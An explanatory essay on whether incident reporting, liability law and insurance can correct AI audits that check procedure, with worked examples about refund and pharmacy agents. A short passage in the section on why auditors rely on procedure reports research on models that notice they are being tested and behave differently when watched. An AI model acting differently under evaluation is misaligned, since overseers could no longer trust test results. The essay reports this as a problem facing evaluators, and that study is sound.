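# Can incidents, lawsuits and insurance keep AI audits honest?

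## Process audits and the ways real outcomes can correct them

In an AI audit, someone examines an AI system, or the company that makes it, and reports whether it meets a standard. The practice comes from accounting and now covers quite different activities. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) separates functional audits, which check whether a system keeps working as intended after release, from compliance audits, which check whether it follows laws, regulations and company policy. Legislators have begun to require compliance audits of the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

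Much AI auditing is process auditing, which checks that an organisation has set procedures and follows them. Testing how the product behaves is a separate job. A restaurant can keep a perfect cleaning log and still make its customers ill, but eventually customers complain, somebody sues, and the next inspector looks harder. It is much less clear whether harm from AI systems can correct AI audits in the same way.

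### What a process audit examines

An audit of a frontier developer starts from its safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company will look for in a model, what safeguards it will add if it finds them, and who decides on release. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes what an outside reviewer might look at, from organisation charts and public statements to internal reports and system documentation, then interviews with staff, and at the deepest level the monitoring systems and code. In its cheapest option, a Big Four accounting firm looks only at the charts and public statements.

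Homewood and colleagues also distinguish compliance reviews from adequacy reviews. A compliance review checks whether the company follows its framework. An adequacy review checks whether the framework and the way the company carries it out would contain the risk. A company with a weak framework can pass the compliance review every year by following it.

Illinois and Anthropic both chose audits that check compliance. Anthropic's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promised a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had "adhered to this policy's main procedural commitments". Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, explain each deviation and assess the company's internal controls. An earlier, engrossed text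 of the act has the auditor check whether the developer has named senior people to carry out the rules and given them the power to do it. That text also gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the job, so a determined auditor could investigate closely. But the developer largely wrote the standard it is audited against, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) says the audits confirm that companies comply with their own standards.

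Outside the frontier companies, the usual reference is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Its auditors check whether management processes exist, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that they do not check whether the staff understand what they are managing.

*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes how staff at the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca experienced such an audit. The auditors interviewed key decision-makers and read sample documents. They did not review source code, data sets or model outputs in detail, which surprised some of the staff. One of them asked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

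### Why auditors fall back on procedure

Examining the AI itself is harder than it sounds, because test results carry over badly to real use. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found this, and *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* repeats it. One reason, specific to recent models, is that a model may notice it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes how this can distort the results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because it can tell that nothing in the simulation is real. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test far more often during such tests than in ordinary use. Simulating ordinary use brought three measures of this awareness to within 2.6 times their real-world rates, which narrows the gap but does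 not close it.

Limited access also makes models harder to check than paperwork. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators have only the access an ordinary user has, and that companies often update their systems without letting evaluators back in. An accurate finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. An approval form doesn't change when the model does, and a person with no training in machine learning can check its date. Judges reviewing government agencies are in a similar position. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that they can verify that an agency produced its documents and followed its procedures, but not that the documents are accurate or the procedures adequate.

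Some sources also defend process audits on their merits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) calls poor governance the primary failure mode in real incidents: systems discriminate because no process required a fairness check before release, not because the bias could not be fixed. This is plausible, but it is better read as a judgement from audit experience than as a statistic. Homewood and colleagues cite research finding that employees work better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior management.

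### Power's theory of auditing

The best-known account of how process audits go wrong is Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1999). Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued that governments and the public had come to expect far more of audits than auditors could deliver.

Power argues that checking the work itself is expensive, and gets more so as organisations grow, so auditors instead give an opinion on the organisation's own system for checking its work. He calls this the control of control. *Auditing of AI* (2024) describes a similar shift in finance, from verifying written records to the risk-based audits of the 1980s, which assessed organisational processes. This kind of audit requires the organisation to make itself auditable by leaving a trail that an auditor can follow, and the trail becomes a product in its own right.

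The audit trail may become disconnected from the work. For example, a compliance office may write risk assessments while engineers ship on their original schedule, with little contact between the two. Alternatively, people may reshape their work around what an auditor can see. According to a case study of Power's research prepared for the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, value-for-money audits of public services promised attention to outcomes but tended to focus on measurable outputs and cost. Power also noticed that when audits fail, people usually ask for more auditing.

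None of this shows how often an AI developer's practice differs from its paperwork. Power based his theory on accounting and public administration, and it describes a tendency without estimating how common it is. He later acknowledged in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019) that audits need not do damage and may add value. Financial auditing does have an eventual outside check. Enron's auditors approved its accounts but could not keep it solvent, and its collapse exposed the failures of both the company and the audit.

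### The loop from harm back to the audit

Outcome feedback is information or cost that comes back to a developer, auditor or insurer from what a system did in use. Five things have to happen before it can correct an audit.

1. An event happens. The system causes harm, or nearly does.
2. Someone records it.
3. Someone traces it to a cause.
4. Someone bears a consequence, such as damages, a fine or a higher insurance premium.
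5. The developer changes the product, or the auditors change what they look for.

Suppose a shoe retailer buys an AI agent to run its customer chat and lets it pay refunds of up to $100 without approval. The agent's developer passed its process audit in the spring and had a risk assessment for the payments feature, signed by a manager. In the autumn the retailer starts sending some orders in two parcels. When one of those customers asks for a refund, the agent treats each parcel as a separate order and refunds the full price twice. By Christmas it has done this 1,400 times, overpaying by an average of $60, and the retailer has lost $84,000.

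If all goes well, a bookkeeper spots the gap in January, an engineer finds the fault in the logs, and the developer pays the retailer back. The auditor learns that a signed risk assessment missed the fault and starts asking developers to run real past orders through their agents before release, though any of these steps can fail.

An incident that would reveal a fault may not happen in time. No order shipped in two parcels in the spring, so the agent had a clean record despite its fault in handling such orders. Waiting for an incident is good enough when the fault affects refunds, but not when the first incident would be a catastrophe.

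An AI system's error may never be recorded. If it refunds customers too much money, they rarely write in about it, and monitoring software that looks for failed payments will find none. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. What gets recorded also depends on how an incident is defined. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a batch of mistaken refunds that a clerk stops before the money leaves. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts near harms, but the definitions of the OECD and the EU AI Act cover only harm that occurred. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries do collect them.

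The cause may stay in dispute. The retailer blames the model, and the developer blames the retailer's database, which lists the full price for each parcel. Either could be right, since failures often arise where systems connect. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single company sees all the signals, and that AI agents' memory systems may not let anyone trace an incident to its origin. If the retailer deletes its chat logs after thirty days to protect customers' privacy, the cause may never be established.

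The wrong party may also pay. The contract might cap the developer's liability at a month's fees, or the retailer might decide that $84,000 is not worth a lawsuit. The retailer's insurance policy might contain an exclusion, a clause that removes a kind of loss from coverage. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers already exclude all AI-related harms. The retailer then bears the whole loss, even though the developer could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

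The last step can go the way Power would expect. The developer fixes the fault for this one customer. Next year's audit checklist asks whether the developer has a written refund policy, so the developer writes one. The audit has changed in response to the fault, but still nobody has tested a refund.

Real outcomes do sometimes lead to better oversight. In 1937 a medicine containing sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in the United States, and as a result the government began requiring its approval before drugs could be sold. Brundage and colleagues cite this as one of several cases in which serious oversight came only after a disaster.

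### Informing and giving incentives

Outcomes affect this loop in two ways. They show the developer, the auditor and anyone else who hears about them where a system fails, and they give a developer that expects to pay for failures a reason to look for them. Either effect can easily occur without the other. If the retailer and the developer settle in private, the developer has paid, but no other company learns about the fault with two-parcel orders. If the developer reports the fault to an agency that publishes it but cannot make the developer pay, other companies learn about it, but the developer is no worse off.

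Incentives can also influence a developer before it has harmed anyone, as long as it believes it would have to pay, whereas information becomes available only after an event or at least a near miss. This difference is large for rare catastrophes, which leave little or no record to learn from.

Real outcomes can reach audits through three channels. The first, **incident reporting**, mainly provides information. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under wider definitions, nearly did. Reporting laws require developers to tell a public body about certain incidents by a deadline, which is 72 hours in Illinois. California's frontier AI law openly aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026).

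Liability mainly gives developers incentives, because a court may order them to pay people their systems have harmed. Under negligence, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, so a good process audit can be part of its defence. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however much care it took, so the audit is no defence. Both rules are weaker against a "judgment-proof" company, one that could not pay in full for the harm it might cause, because damages beyond its means don't deter it. Lawsuits can also provide information when they make internal documents public.

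Insurance could both assess risk in advance and correct that assessment using real outcomes. Before offering cover, an insurer assesses the customer's risk and sets a price, which is called underwriting. It may later adjust the premium to reflect the customer's own claims, which is called experience rating. But insurance also creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers also worry about correlated losses, which hit many policyholders at once from a shared cause. A fault in one model used by thousands of firms would cause such losses. When ordinary insurers won't offer cover, companies sometimes form a mutual insurer, which is owned by its policyholders.

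### Four positions

People disagree about whether incidents, lawsuits and insurance can keep audits honest when those audits mostly check procedure. Some would rely on liability, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it does has reason to look past its own paperwork. Some would rely on insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk and so have a motive to inspect. Advocates of mandatory reporting think that nobody can price or punish failures, or learn much from them, until someone is collecting them. Others do not want to wait for harm, and would put the effort into better tests and deeper audits before release. Brundage and colleagues take this last view, and hope for progress "without catastrophe as a necessary catalyst". These views can overlap, since Brundage and colleagues also want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks.

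## The case for making developers pay for harm

A lawsuit over an AI system starts with an injury. The injured person's lawyers have to show what the system did and how it led to the harm, and the developer's procedures come up later, if at all. An auditor starts with the procedures and may never examine the system itself. Supporters of liability think this difference can keep developers honest. If a company expects to pay whenever its system injures someone, a clean audit report doesn't reduce what it owes, so it has to care how the system behaves. It may still hire auditors, but it now wants ones who find faults, because fixing a fault early costs less than a lawsuit.

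Liability also requires outsiders to know less. Before an auditor can call a system safe enough, someone has to define "safe enough", and nobody can do that well for frontier models. A court looks at one event that has already happened. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, applies this reasoning to AI in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Developers understand the capabilities and weaknesses of their models far better than regulators do, and Weil wants to make them use that knowledge by having them pay for the harm they cause "regardless of whether they followed best practices".

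### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

The economic theory is older than the AI debate. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before one. A mandatory audit is a safety rule of this kind. He found that the better choice depends on four factors.

The case for liability depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A company usually learns what could go wrong, and what it would cost to prevent, through its ordinary work, while a regulator has to investigate. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, so it works well when the company knows more than the regulator. It works less well when a risk can be discovered only through research that no single company has reason to pay for.

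Another factor is whether the company can pay. Lawsuits do little to restrain a firm that can't be made to pay damages, while a safety rule applies to rich and poor firms alike.

Liability also depends on victims suing. They may not know what hurt them, may be unable to prove it, or may each have lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Every harm that never leads to a lawsuit weakens developers' incentive to prevent harm.

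Finally, the cost of running the system favours liability. Courts spend money mostly after something has gone wrong, while inspectors visit careful and careless firms every year.

Shavell thought that societies had, broadly, chosen sensibly between liability and safety regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, he showed why neither alone leads companies to take the right precautions. The regulator lacks information, and a company may not be sued or may be unable to pay for the harm, so using both is generally better.

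Frontier AI only partly fits this scheme. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which supports liability, although their test results are a poor guide to how the models behave in real use. The largest developers could pay for most ordinary harms, but not for a catastrophe. Lawsuits are a weak deterrent even for modest harms, because an injured person may not know that an AI system was involved, or whose it was. Anyone who would rely on liability alone has to explain why developers' limited ability to pay and the difficulty of suing them will matter less for AI than Shavell's theory suggests.

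### What a safeguard is worth to a developer

Suppose a developer is about to release an agent that fills pharmacy orders for hospitals. Its engineers think there is a 5% chance that the agent will someday cause $200 million in harm. A $4 million safeguard that checks every order against the patient's records would cut that chance to 2%.

The safeguard reduces the expected harm from $10 million (5% of $200 million) to $4 million. It prevents $6 million of expected harm and costs $4 million, so it is worth buying. A developer that has to pay for all the harm it does will buy it without an auditor telling it to.

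Now suppose only half of such harms lead to payment, because some victims never trace the harm to the agent and others can't prove it. The safeguard still prevents $6 million of expected harm, but it saves the developer only $3 million. That is less than its $4 million cost, so the developer releases the agent without the safeguard. In this example, the developer buys the safeguard only if it expects to pay for more than two-thirds of the harm.

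A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes makes the same calculation. If this developer had only $100 million to lose, the safeguard would again save it $3 million. Courts could make up for harms that never lead to lawsuits by raising damages in the cases they do hear, which is one economic argument for punitive damages.

A regulator that knew these numbers could order the safeguard. But if it wrongly believed that the safeguard would cut the chance of harm only from 5% to 4%, preventing $2 million of expected harm, it would see no reason to require it. An auditor who checks only that the developer has a written medication-safety policy won't notice that the safeguard is missing. This is why Shavell favoured using both regulation and liability, because rules can constrain developers that expect to escape paying for harm, and liability can encourage precautions that no rule-maker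 has thought of.

Even if courts work perfectly, the developer acts on its own estimate of the risk, and liability does not make that estimate accurate. If its engineers are optimistic and believe that the safeguard would cut the chance of harm from 2% to 1%, the developer will value it at $2 million and decline it, even under full liability. The prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to check the estimate, but for a rare harm there may be little evidence to check it against.

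### How negligence leads back to paperwork

The example assumed that the developer pays for whatever harm it causes. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. In principle, this can work just as well. A court would compare the safeguard's $4 million cost with the $6 million of harm it prevents, conclude that a reasonable developer would have bought it, and hold a developer liable for not doing so. The American judge Learned Hand made this kind of comparison explicit in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A developer that expects courts to reason this way buys the safeguard to avoid liability.

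But the court now needs the 5% and the 2%, which are engineers' guesses about a new product, and a jury can't verify them any more easily than an auditor can. Asking what other developers do is much simpler. If none of them checks orders against patient records, leaving out the check looks reasonable. The developer can also submit a risk assessment signed by a manager, a release policy and last year's audit report as evidence of care. The trial can then turn into a second process audit, carried out years later by people with less technical training than the first auditors.

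If the developer expects to pay nothing as long as it does what the rest of the industry does, the safeguard gives it no advantage in court.

Courts do not have to defer to industry custom. In 1932 Hand's court held a tug company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Still, Weil thinks AI developers will usually avoid liability if they follow standard practice. In a hypothetical he wrote before GPT-5 existed, OpenAI does all the usual training, testing and simulated attacks before releasing the model, but someone tricks it into ignoring its safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Weil argues that OpenAI would probably not be liable, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

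Negligence also leaves out the biggest decision, which is whether to take the risk at all. When a driver in an SUV runs someone over, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or should have made the trip. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, asking whether the developer ran the standard tests but not whether it should have released the model. Process audits have a similar gap, because an auditor can confirm that the right people approved a release without judging whether they should have.

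Under strict liability, the injured person still has to prove that the system caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless, so industry habits and the developer's files do not decide who pays. The pharmacy developer expects to pay $10 million without the safeguard and $4 million with it, and a good audit report changes neither figure. The developer also has reason to consider precautions that no court would think to ask about, such as starting with three hospitals or waiting six months. The drawback is that a developer that took every sensible precaution still expects to pay $4 million. Supporters regard that as the true cost of the product, while critics regard it as a penalty on careful companies.

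### Weil's argument for frontier AI

The strict liability Weil argues for is an old doctrine. People who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Such activities are uncommon and create large risks even when done with care. Weil argues that training and releasing frontier models fits this description, and that courts can and should say so.

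He gives his main economic reason in *The limits of liability* (2024). Developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable models, while most of the risk falls on people who never agreed to it. Customers can refuse to buy a product that harms them, but they have much less reason to avoid one that harms strangers.

Weil's argument against a "best practices" test responds to Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill to regulate frontier developers. Anthropic wrote to lawmakers that it preferred holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes to enforcement before any harm. Under its proposal, a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices or accepted standards and this helped cause the catastrophe. Weil replied that Anthropic, in the same letter, had described best practices in AI safety as "the subject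 of original scientific research". If nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model safe, a developer can follow every known practice, release something dangerous, and not have to pay under Anthropic's rule. Weil writes that the responsible course is sometimes to hold the model back until methods improve, and that only a developer that must pay for harm regardless of its practices has a financial reason to do so.

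He compares AI with nuclear power to argue that regulation can't replace liability. Regulators know how to make reactors safe, so they can write rules for them. For frontier AI, he says, no rules would ensure safety short of a ban on systems above some level of capability.

Strict liability could slow useful technology, but Weil argues that if the benefits exceed the risks, developers and their customers can cover the cost through higher prices and carry on at about the same pace. Liability would slow development much only when the expected harm began to rival the benefits, and at that point society should want a slowdown.

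This is a good answer if developers capture most of the benefits, but sometimes they don't. A model that speeds up research on a neglected disease might greatly help patients who pay the developer nothing, while the developer pays for all the harm. Strict liability would then discourage work that is worth doing. American lawmakers have often worried about this. The policy writer Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, lists COVID vaccines and rocket launches among the technologies that received protection from lawsuits.

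Weil concedes that liability handles some problems badly, most clearly the underfunding of safety research. Research findings are a public good because many companies can use the same idea at once, and it is hard to keep competitors from learning it. Suppose a $10 million research project would reduce expected liability by $3 million at each of five developers. The project is worth $15 million to them together, but no single developer gains enough to pay for it, even if all five are strictly liable for every harm. Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy as remedies. He adds that liability may not fully correct the distorted incentives of developers racing for a market in which the winner takes nearly everything.

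Some harms would never produce a lawsuit. If people use AI to spread misinformation during an election, probably nobody could sue. If a lab publishes details that help its rivals catch up, and the leading labs then rush out careless products, nobody could sensibly sue the lab that published. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules, and government agencies using AI would often be immune from suit. In all of these cases, an auditor's mistake could do real damage without a court examining it. The same is true of a catastrophe with no smaller accident before it, which Weil also counts among the limits of liability.

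### Certificates as a defence in court

Several states are considering laws under which passing an audit would help a company when someone sues it. Most of these proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to check AI products against safety goals. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets" and to Ball's "private governance". Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

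Connecticut has made the defence law. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 and may approve up to five IVOs. Each applicant names the harms it will check for, proposes an acceptable level of risk for each, and explains how it will measure whether models stay within that level. IVOs could therefore test how a model behaves, but how much they test will depend on what they propose and what the department accepts.

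A developer whose model passes can show its certificate in court when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, if the state approved the IVO to check for that harm. It can't use the certificate against the attorney general or a state agency. It also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, materially misled the IVO, or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

This is far from immunity, because the lawsuit still goes ahead and the jury may decide that the certificate proves little. A defendant in a negligence case could often offer such evidence anyway, so the act may do as much to limit the use of certificates as to encourage it. Connecticut's senators had first considered a "safe harbor program", but they struck it from an earlier bill in the same amendment that added the pilot, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB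 5* (2026).

The act also lets the commissioner suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if a certified model causes the type of harm the IVO claimed to guard against, and this reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. This gives IVOs a reason to get their certificates right. But the commissioner has to learn of the harm and trace it to the IVO's methods, and even then may choose not to act. The official evaluation of the pilot is due by the end of 2028, fifteen months after the pilot starts. Injury suits rarely reach a verdict that quickly, so the evaluators will probably have to assess the certificates before any jury has reached a verdict.

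According to Weil, California considered a stronger defence in an earlier version of SB 813, which would have shielded developers from injury claims if they met the standards of an accredited private body. The amended bill, which the legislature passed in August 2026, requires a state agency to certify IVOs by January 2028 (Stan 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). The agency will bring together working groups to set standards and procedures for the IVOs, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license IVOs.

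Weil objects that a full shield narrows developers' incentives. A developer that has to pay for harm will consider every precaution that is worth its cost, while one with a shield has reason "to do only what earns the shield".

The pharmacy example shows how this could happen and why a partial defence is harder to judge. Suppose the developer would otherwise pay for all harm, and the IVO's standard does not mention checking orders against patient records. If the certificate persuaded juries to side with the developer two times in ten, this safeguard would save the developer $4.8 million, so it would still spend $4 million on it. If the certificate persuaded them four times in ten, the saving would fall to $3.6 million, and the developer would not buy the safeguard. It would then have passed its audit and released a more dangerous product than it would have without the audit.

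Courts and auditors would also learn less. When a liability shield ends a lawsuit early, it cuts short the search through the developer's internal documents, which might have shown what the auditor missed.

Supporters reply that few companies would volunteer for verification without some legal benefit. Fathom calls Connecticut's defence "a meaningful market incentive for voluntary participation". Ball, arguing from the industry's side, expects courts to extend liability to AI eventually. He suggests as one compromise that companies meeting agreed best practices should be safe from lawsuits. Under that compromise, a company with a better idea could ignore the best practices and rely on its insurance.

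The supporters' reply is strongest where liability is already weak. In the earlier case, where only half of harms lead to payment, the developer expects to pay $5 million and does not buy the safeguard. If an IVO requires the safeguard and its certificate gives a complete shield, the developer spends $4 million on the safeguard, pays nothing in court, and comes out ahead if the audit costs less than $1 million. The audit then makes the product safer when liability alone would not have. With a weaker defence that only halves the chance of paying, the developer would spend $4 million on the safeguard and still expect to pay $1 million in damages, plus the audit fee, so it would not seek the certificate.

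A defence strong enough to attract companies that face little legal risk also removes most of that risk, and safety then depends on whether the IVO requires the right things. It is doubtful at present that it would. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same group warns that a badly built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Weil adds that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVOs.

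Lawmakers can also require companies to be audited. Illinois did so, and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would do the same for the largest developers. Where audits are compulsory, a state doesn't need to offer a defence to persuade companies to volunteer.

### The law at the end of 2026

The European Union is about to come closer to strict liability for AI than the United States has. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

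The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving claims about complex systems. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reads it as an acknowledgement that people harmed by AI are at an evidentiary disadvantage. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

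Under these rules, the court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. If the product met every requirement, the court takes that into account but can still find a defect. A maker can escape liability, however, by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence could be important for AI models, whose faults often surprise their own developers.

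Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain losses, chiefly death, injury, and damage to property or data. The shoe retailer whose agent overpaid $84,000 in refunds could not claim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other lawsuits over AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Claims outside the product rules therefore depend on each country's own fault law.

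In the United States, liability for AI is mostly a matter of state law, and Weil judged in 2024 that negligence was the only route clearly open. American product liability is less strict for design defects than it looks. Ball points out that the influential 1998 restatement of the law, a guide for judges, moved towards judging design defects by weighing risks against usefulness, which resembles negligence. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so most complaints about one will concern its design. Courts will again have to compare precautions, using numbers that are hard to check.

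Software companies have extra protection, which Ball calls a "liability wall". It is hard to prove that an intangible product caused physical harm and hard to say what a careful programmer would have done, and users accept contracts that disclaim most liability. This protection has begun to weaken. Ball cites the case against Snap over a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the suit against Character.AI over the suicide of a Florida boy.

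In October 2026 a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A bipartisan House draft from June, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, but would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". That ban would probably block a state statute making frontier developers strictly liable, but not ordinary negligence law, which applies to everyone.

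## The case for letting insurers price and inspect AI risk

An auditor who wrongly passes an AI system usually keeps the fee. An insurer that makes the same mistake charges too little for cover and then has to pay the claims. If it charges too much, it can lose the customer to a competitor. Weil thinks this makes insurers better judges of AI developers than approved verifiers with no money at stake. An insurer that loses money when a clean audit report turns out to be wrong has a reason to check for itself how the system behaves.

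Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* about the firms that already sell checks on AI systems. By some estimates the UK alone has more than 500 such firms, and few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation body. Missing a fault may hurt their reputation, but they have no financial stake to match the risk they assess.

The report's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and maintains an audit standard for AI agents. The company would gain if insurers took on the role Trout proposes. The other authors, who include Weil, come from insurers, universities and AI developers, so the main advocates of this position are not independent of one another.

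### What an insurer can do

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the tools insurers use to keep losses down. One is the deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays. If the developer of the shoe retailer's refund agent had insurance with a $20,000 deductible, it would pay $20,000 of the $84,000 loss, so it would have some reason to test the agent first.

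Insurers can also charge riskier customers more. They may judge risk from past claims or from what they can see in advance, such as what a system does and what safeguards it has. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests tying premiums to safety standards and certification. That would bring back the paperwork problem if the certificate only shows that the company followed its procedures.

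An insurer can refuse cover or offer it only on conditions. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login. Trout imagines AI insurers requiring defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Riedenstein (2025) argues in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that even insurers' reluctance to cover AI gives companies a reason to adopt safety standards.

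An insurer can keep inspecting after it sells the policy. Some American car insurers offer drivers a chance at a discount if they let the insurer record their driving. Trout cites a study which found that safer drivers tended to accept, and that they became 30% safer still after accepting.

When a customer makes a claim, the insurer investigates and may refuse to pay if the customer broke the terms of the policy. Trout and colleagues want AI claims investigators to reconstruct each incident from the agent's logs. In the refund case, an investigator could give the same orders to the underlying model without the developer's software, to see whether the model or the software was at fault. The investigator would also ask whether the developer had ignored warnings from its own tests, which might not appear in a signed risk assessment. But a full investigation is expensive, and they concede that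 few claims will be large enough to justify one.

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research too. In Weil's example of the $10 million project that would save each of five developers $3 million, no single developer had enough reason to pay. An insurer covering all five might fund the project, because it could save $15 million in claims. American car insurers founded an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. According to Trout and colleagues, the risk of serious injury in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and much of the gain came from design changes that the ratings prompted. But a competing insurer can offer lower premiums to customers who have become safer, without having paid for the research.

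### Trout's model

Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem called moral hazard. The pharmacy agent described earlier has a 5% chance of causing $200 million in harm, and a $4 million safeguard would cut that chance to 2%. Suppose its developer buys insurance for all of that harm, and the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place. The insurer charges $10 million, the amount it expects to pay in claims. The developer would have bought the safeguard if it were uninsured, but now the safeguard saves it nothing, so it releases the agent without it.

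A deductible only partly solves this problem. If the developer pays the first $50 million of any loss, the safeguard saves it only $1.5 million. The deductible would have to exceed $133 million before the safeguard was worth buying. The insurer would do better to send an engineer to check for the safeguard, then charge $4 million if it is there and $10 million if it isn't.

In Trout's model, being insured makes a company less careful (moral hazard), while the insurer's prices, inspections and conditions make it more careful. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard, which Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". If the insurer makes too little effort, there is more harm than there would be without insurance.

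The model also implies a limit to how much good an insurer can do. The pharmacy developer would have bought the safeguard without insurance, so even a perfect inspector could only restore that level of care. Insurance can improve on it only if something already leads companies to take too little care without insurance.

Trout thinks several things lead frontier AI developers to take too little care. Their ability to pay for a disaster is limited, competition for customers may lead them to neglect safety, and startup founders tend to be overconfident. The company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risk. In the previous section, the developer's optimistic engineers valued the safeguard at only $2 million and declined it. An insurer with a more accurate estimate could offer them a $6 million discount on their premium for adopting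 it, and they would buy it without changing their minds about the risk.

This works only if the insurer's estimate is better, and Trout admits that nearly all the relevant expertise is in the AI industry. An insurer may have to base its prices on rough measures, such as the company's size and the industry that uses its product. Trout argues that even rough pricing helps, because companies that do more of a risky activity would pay more. But it would not reward a company for doing the same activity more safely.

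Gaps in liability also weaken insurance. If only half of the pharmacy agent's harms lead to payment, the safeguard saves the insurer too little to justify a large enough discount. Harms that nobody can sue over do not affect the premium.

An insurer makes money by reducing claims, which it can do without reducing harm. It might find that helping a customer win lawsuits is cheaper than helping the customer prevent injuries. Trout calls this the most severe way for the approach to fail, and cites cases in which insurers helped customers bury damaging information or go through box-checking exercises. Such an insurer would add to the paperwork that its own inspections were supposed to look beyond.

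### Where insurers do best

According to Trout, whether insurers are likely to do enough to outweigh moral hazard depends largely on whether they have a few large customers or many small ones. Inspecting a company costs about the same whether its policy is worth $1 million or $1 billion, so insurers look harder at the large ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get disproportionate attention. By this measure, insurers would have good reason to inspect a handful of frontier developers, but would probably only send a questionnaire to thousands of shops with AI refund agents.

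Insurers also try harder when one claim could ruin them. They usually learn about a new kind of risk by selling small policies and seeing what claims come in, but learning about catastrophes that way could bankrupt them. Trout finds some support for this in studies of pollution insurance. Insurance seems to have reduced harm from large accidents such as oil spills, but for frequent, minor pollution it seems to have helped only a little or made companies less careful.

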